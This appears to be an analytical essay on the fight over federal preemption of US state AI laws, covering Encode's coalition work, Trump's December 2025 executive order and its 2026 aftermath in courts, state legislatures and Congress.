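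Americans for Responsible Innovation makes similar claims about its own role. MacKenzie wrote in *Trump Admin Leaks Draft AI Law Preemption Exec Order* that the group had "helped to organize" a coalition of more than 130 advocacy groups in June and the letter from 260 legislators, and had gathered over 25,000 petitions from voters. Demand Progress also says it led a campaign against the summer ban.

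These claims can be reconciled for the summer fight. A coalition letter from that fight, posted on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, names four groups above the alphabetical list: Common Sense Media, Encode, the Young People's Alliance and Americans for Responsible Innovation. They shared the leadership, so each could truthfully say that it had organised the coalition, and "we built" is accurate if "we" includes the other three.

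Encode's account is harder to reconcile with the events of the autumn. Demand Progress convened the largest letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation publicised the one from state lawmakers, and the attorneys general and whistleblower groups wrote their own. Encode's visible contribution to the defence-bill fight was one signature among about 255. It may have done much more in private. Its staff had lobbied the Senate on preemption in the summer, and running a coalition consists largely of calls and shared drafts that never become public. "Still run" could fairly describe that work, but there is no public evidence to check it against.

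Accounts of the defeat from outside Encode emphasize other causes. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits an alliance ranging from Bannon to Senator Bernie Sanders, including child-safety groups and "traditional AI safety advocates". It does not name Encode, which fits both of the last two descriptions. It also blames Scalise and Cruz for their own defeat. They were probably willing to negotiate, but they united people who agreed on almost nothing else by starting with preemption and no meaningful federal standard.

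Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said that the industry had "activated a movement that clapped back" (MacKenzie, *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*). He named parents, faith leaders and workers as part of that movement. Carson had an obvious interest in crediting the campaigners, but he did not claim the victory for his own group.

The Senate's rules may have mattered as much as any campaign. Republicans held 53 seats, so they needed at least seven votes from the other side to reach 60. In a letter on 20 November, the Office of Senator Markey (2025) urged Democrats to commit to opposing the whole defence bill over preemption, and Schatz had already promised to block it. Punchbowl had predicted on the first day, in a report reprinted in The Tech Oversight Project's *ALERT* (2025), that the leaders would need support from some of the members who had killed the summer ban.

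Congress never voted on the provision, so there is no roll call to show who changed their mind, and no member of Congress is known to have named Encode as the reason. The advocacy groups together probably made a difference. They made preemption look politically risky to Democrats who might have traded it for something, and gave wavering Republicans evidence that voters cared. But with so many organisations involved, and the leadership so short of votes and time, the attempt would most likely have failed even without Encode. Encode more plausibly made a difference in May and June, when opponents still had to build the coalition that was available to them all in November.

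### Encode and the executive order

Attention moved to the White House about a day after the victory in Congress. On Wednesday 3 December a rumour spread that Trump would sign an executive order after all, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks* (2025). Other groups had already criticised the leaked draft in November. Hendrix quoted several statements, including one in which Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that a president "cannot preempt state laws through an executive order, full stop".

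Encode's contribution before the signing was to join a letter asking Trump not to go ahead, *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy*, from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. The signatories were very different from those of the 19 November letter, and included the Center for Arizona Policy, Kansas Family Voice and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Encode, Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the David's Legacy Foundation were among the few groups to sign both. Social conservatives belonged to Trump's own coalition, whereas he was never likely to listen to Greenpeace and the unions that had signed the earlier letter.

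The signatories asked him to lead Congress towards "a robust federal standard for child safety and AI", but one that "does not tie the hands of states from legislating on future threats". A federal law on those terms would set a minimum and let states go further, as many federal environmental laws do. Companies would still have to follow California's rules as well as the federal ones, which Sacks and Andreessen Horowitz wanted to avoid. As in July, Encode had endorsed a more demanding position than the one Calvin described in June.

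Trump signed the order on 11 December, and Billen responded that day in an NPR report on LAist, *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*. He said that even if courts overturned everything in it, the order would have a huge "chilling effect on states' willingness to protect their residents", because they would all fear an attack from the administration. He thought the order was meant "to create massive legal uncertainty and gray areas" in which companies could do as they liked.

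Other critics mostly attacked the order's legality. DeSantis posted that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action". Carson predicted in MacKenzie's *President Signs Preemption Executive Order* that it would "hit a brick wall in the courts". If Carson was right, states could ignore the order and wait, but Billen's point was that they might not. A legislature deciding whether to pass an AI bill has to consider the cost of defending it against the Justice Department and the chance of losing broadband money, years before a court settles anything. The order doesn't define "onerous", which makes the risk harder to judge.

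Billen offered no evidence that the administration wanted uncertainty more than it wanted to win its cases, but his argument doesn't depend on that claim. The chilling effect is plausible but hard to measure, since there is no record of bills that nobody introduced. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, so the order did not completely deter New York. But New York is rich and has plenty of lawyers, so a small rural state that was counting on its broadband money would be a better test.

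## What the order has done, and where the two sides disagree

By December 2026, a year after Trump signed the order, no court had struck down a state AI law because of it, and there was no report of a state losing federal money over such a law. The administration had missed most of the order's deadlines. States had kept passing AI laws, and one in Illinois goes further than either of the laws Encode was defending in 2025. Some evidence supports the chilling effect Billen predicted, but it comes mainly from Republican-run states.

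### The missed deadlines

The attorney general created the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026, a day before the deadline, in a Justice Department memo that repeats the order's wording. No other measure met its deadline. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) listed three due on 11 March and still missing on 24 April: the Commerce Department's list of "onerous" laws, its rules tying broadband money to those laws, and the FTC's statement on "truthful outputs".

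The FCC had nothing to act on without the list, because its 90 days start only when the list comes out. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom wrote in a Washington Legal Foundation commentary on 22 June 2026 that the Commerce Department had published neither the list nor the broadband rules. There is no sign that it has published either since.

The department is withholding the leftover broadband money from every state, whether or not the state regulates AI. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) puts the amount at about $20 billion, nearly half of the BEAD fund. Arielle Roth, the official in charge, told a House subcommittee on 30 June that rules for spending it would come "this summer". States were still waiting on 30 September (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). So states with AI laws have lost nothing that other states have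 received, but a legislature considering an AI bill can't tell how much broadband money the bill might cost its state.

The FTC (2026) published a proposed statement on 1 July and took comments until the end of the month. It is not known to have announced a final version. The proposal's main example of an offending state law was Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had repealed in May.

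### Two cases in court

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started both court cases. It sued to block the Colorado law on 9 April, and two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case. The department argued that the law breaches the Equal Protection Clause, the Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment, because Colorado made companies prevent unintended differences in how their products treat racial and other groups while allowing deliberate discrimination meant to increase diversity.

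Within days, Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law for the time being, and the court put it on hold. Jung counts this as the Task Force's first win, but that gives the Task Force too much credit. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that the state, xAI and the department jointly asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines because legislators might replace the law. A news report on ArcaMax says lawmakers were already preparing their third attempt to rewrite it when the department joined the case. A narrower law replaced the old one on 14 May, and its duties start in January 2027 (LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026)).

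The lawsuit may have led Colorado's legislators to act sooner, but Governor Polis had wanted changes for two years, and no judge decided whether the old law was constitutional. It is also unclear whether the Justice Department's part in the suit was the Task Force's work. The department did not immediately answer when a reporter asked, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

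The other case concerns Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nude or sexual images. State lawmakers passed the ban by a combined vote of 197 to 1 across both chambers, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). The penalty is $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in late July, days before the ban took effect, arguing that the law restricts free speech.

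In August the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI, this time citing the December order. It argued that Minnesota's definition of an intimate body part was broader than the federal one and would cover a generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. It also warned that excessive state measures could harm national security (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)).

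Judge Donovan Frank refused on 4 September to suspend the ban. His main reason was that xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, which suggested it faced no urgent harm. According to AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he also found that the public interest "steeply" favoured the state, but he did not consider whether xAI's free speech claim was likely to succeed. xAI has appealed.

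The Minnesota case makes one of Billen's 2025 arguments look stronger. He had named deepfake pornography as a harm people would face if Congress overrode state laws, even though the House ban exempted criminal laws. Minnesota's law is civil, so that exemption probably would not have protected it, and the administration has now argued against the law in court.

There is no known case in which the Justice Department itself sued a state over an AI law, or joined a challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. (In November 2026 it announced another AI task force, but that one coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, as Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, explains.)

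### What the states did next

Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, and Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. The Illinois law borrows from the California and New York laws and adds a requirement that developers of the most advanced models hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own safety policies. It passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes. Its sponsor, the Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, said of Trump's threat, "I don’t know if you’ve met Illinois, but we’re pretty independent" (Levy 2026, *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*). Encode says it helped pass the bill and stood beside Governor JB Pritzker when he signed it.

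States also passed many narrower laws. Levy names Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, all Republican-led, among the states that restricted how chatbots interact with people. An official at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told him that legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before.

In Utah, however, legislators were considering a bill modelled on the California and New York laws when the White House told them in a one-sentence memo that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then stalled. In Florida, the state House refused to take up Governor DeSantis's AI bill, which included parental controls on chatbots, and its speaker said Trump had made clear that Washington should be in charge.

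These are the best examples of a chilling effect, but neither depended on the order's legal mechanisms. Republican legislators had political reasons to listen to a Republican president, and he could have sent the Utah memo without signing an order.

Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 29 states that had enacted AI laws by mid-2026. It suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing such laws without greatly reducing the number of laws. That fits Utah and Florida, but the comparison with 2025 is rough. The 2025 total of 38 states covers the whole year, while some legislatures had not finished their 2026 sessions.

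### The burden on developers

Few of the 1,000 or more state AI bills that Sacks counted became law. BusinessGhana reported that states adopted more than 100 measures in 2025. S&P Global, citing the tracking firm Multistate.ai, puts the figure at 145, up more than half from 2024. The totals depend on how each counter defines an AI law.

The BusinessGhana article also mentions a study that found 69% of the 2025 laws placed no requirements on AI developers. If that is right, between 30 and 45 of the year's laws placed requirements on them. The article does not name the study, so it is hard to check how the researchers classified a law that binds only an employer or a hospital but still leads the developer to change its product.

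Some of the 2026 laws show why the share could be so high. Colorado's replacement law requires companies that use AI in hiring, housing or banking to tell people when it influences a decision about them. Since October, Connecticut employers have had to disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). These duties fall mainly on the businesses that use AI. Andreessen Horowitz itself thinks states should be able to regulate many uses of AI.

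Supporters of an override have better evidence than the number of state bills. A developer that sells nationally has to meet the strictest state's rules, even if every other state does nothing. New York helped by rewriting its law to match California's, but Illinois then added an audit requirement, and the next state could add something else. Colorado also left companies uncertain for two years by passing a law in 2024, delaying it, and replacing it before it took effect.

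Opponents of federal override can cite the same events. Colorado narrowed its law without Congress forcing it to, and Levy found that lawmakers elsewhere had moved from broad bills to more targeted ones after governors objected. The three frontier laws are also similar enough that a company can probably write one safety plan and use it, with adjustments, in all three states. The companies that must pay for an audit are among the richest developers.

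Neither side has good figures for what the differences between state laws cost. The study of small companies' profits that Perault and Ramaswamy cited for Andreessen Horowitz is about Europe's privacy law, a single law for the European Union. It suggests that strict rules hurt small companies more than large ones, and that would be true of a strict federal law too.

An override would also leave companies exposed to state lawsuits under older laws. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, accusing it of breaking their ordinary consumer protection laws in how it marketed ChatGPT as safe, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. Even the ten-year ban would probably have allowed those suits. On this evidence, the case for one set of rules on how companies develop frontier models is reasonable, but the case for overriding state AI laws in general is poor.

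### Whether Congress will replace the state laws

In March 2026 the White House published the proposal for Congress that the order had called for. Axios described the four-page document as closer to a list of priorities than a plan. In it, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to legislate on child safety, intellectual property and free speech. The same month, Senator Blackburn, whose change of mind had helped defeat the 2025 ban, released a draft bill that would override state laws conflicting with its provisions.

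On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more detailed proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act, to collect comments before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026)). It would preempt state regulation "specifically targeting artificial intelligence model development" for three years. States could keep generally applicable laws and laws on how people distribute, sell or use AI.

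This is close to the division that Andreessen Horowitz had proposed, and much narrower than the ten-year ban. But it would cover the laws that matter most to Encode. Much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 is about how companies manage risks while developing frontier models. Some duties, such as publishing a report before releasing a model, might instead count as rules on distribution, and courts would probably have to decide.

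The draft would also create federal rules. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists transparency and audits among its main provisions, and Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) says the draft addresses catastrophic risks. So the most effective objection of 2025, that Congress would remove state laws without replacing them, no longer applies in that simple form.

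The coalition against preemption opposed it anyway. In Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a group of organisations told congressional leaders that parts of the draft were worth passing on their own, but that the ban on state regulation was "the heart of this proposal" and "the rest is wrapping". In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), state lawmakers also objected that three years was a long time to restrict them while the technology was changing so quickly.

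The AI developer Anthropic argued that any preemption should be narrow and that ambiguous cases should go to the states. A House commission on AI, co-chaired by the Democrat Valerie Foushee, said the draft could not be a basis for productive talks. The Washington Examiner called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but industry and labour groups also opposed it.

Congress had not passed any of these proposals by December. That is the opponents' best evidence, since Republicans controlled both chambers all year and the president wanted a law. Supporters can fairly reply that the coalition helped block the federal rules it says are missing. A bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general also wants such rules, and in September it asked Congress for a comprehensive framework immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls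 on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). Democrats won control of Congress in November, so from January any preemption law will need their agreement, probably in exchange for stronger federal rules.

On its home page, Encode takes no position on the White House framework or the Obernolte–Trahan draft, and says only that it still runs its coalition against "congressional attempts to block state AI laws". That wording sounds absolute, as do some of the letters Encode signed in 2025, but Calvin's offer in June 2025 was more flexible, and Encode's statement that month objected specifically to losing state protections without federal ones to replace them. Revanur also argued that state laws help opponents refuse a weaker federal law, which would make little sense if Encode meant to refuse every federal law that displaced state laws.

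Encode would most likely accept preemption only if it came with adequate federal rules. Its standard for adequate rules has probably risen since Calvin spoke, because Illinois now requires independent audits and a federal law without them would be a step back.

### What a president can do by order

The Utah memo shows that a president can discourage legislators from passing a bill. Removing a law that a state has already passed is much harder, and the order's supporters have proposed several legal ways to do it.

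The order lists the interstate-commerce argument first, but courts have not yet tested the administration's use of it. In Colorado the Justice Department's announcement relied on equal protection, and in Minnesota the main dispute is about free speech. As the Institute for Law & AI pointed out, the order lets the Task Force use any legal ground it can find, so it did not have to rely on interstate commerce. But the equal protection argument depends on a law that tells companies how to treat different groups of people, so it would be of little use against SB 53, which requires safety plans and incident reports.

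Jung, who thinks preemption should be left to Congress, also sees practical limits to suing states. Each lawsuit can deal with only one state law, so a win against Colorado would not have removed the Illinois law. The challenger also has to prove that the law is unconstitutional, and the department would face more obstacles if it sued without a company like xAI as the plaintiff.

The FTC's route is weaker. It relies on the theory that companies deceive customers by obeying some state laws. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the FTC cannot preempt state laws that Congress has left in place, and that the proposed statement would make the commission a judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, argued that a company does not deceive anyone merely by obeying a consumer protection law. *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment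 concerns* (Miller and Whitford, 2026) reports that even some supporters of preemption doubted the proposal would work.

The FTC objects to "undisclosed" ideological aims, so a company could presumably avoid the supposed conflict and obey both governments by telling its customers how a state law affects the product.

Broadband money gives the administration more leverage, because a state that wants the money may comply without a legal challenge. The Constitution gives Congress the power to spend, and the Supreme Court has let Congress attach conditions to grants if it states them clearly and they relate to the purpose of the money. An agency can add only the conditions that the statute allows. Congress created BEAD to build internet connections and did not mention AI laws, and in 2025 the Senate removed a provision that would have linked the two.

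Supporters can answer that the Commerce Department has some discretion over money left after states have paid for their networks. The order also requires the department to explain how a patchwork of AI laws undermines the broadband programme, which is meant to link the two. The link is weak, because a safety plan for a frontier model has no obvious effect on whether a farm gets a fibre cable. But no court can rule on the condition until the department issues it.

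In November, California accepted its BEAD funding but disputed federal conditions that affect its net neutrality rules and its rules on which telephone companies must serve everyone in an area (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). California wants to keep applying both sets of rules. If the Commerce Department adds a condition on AI laws, California could take the same approach to SB 53.
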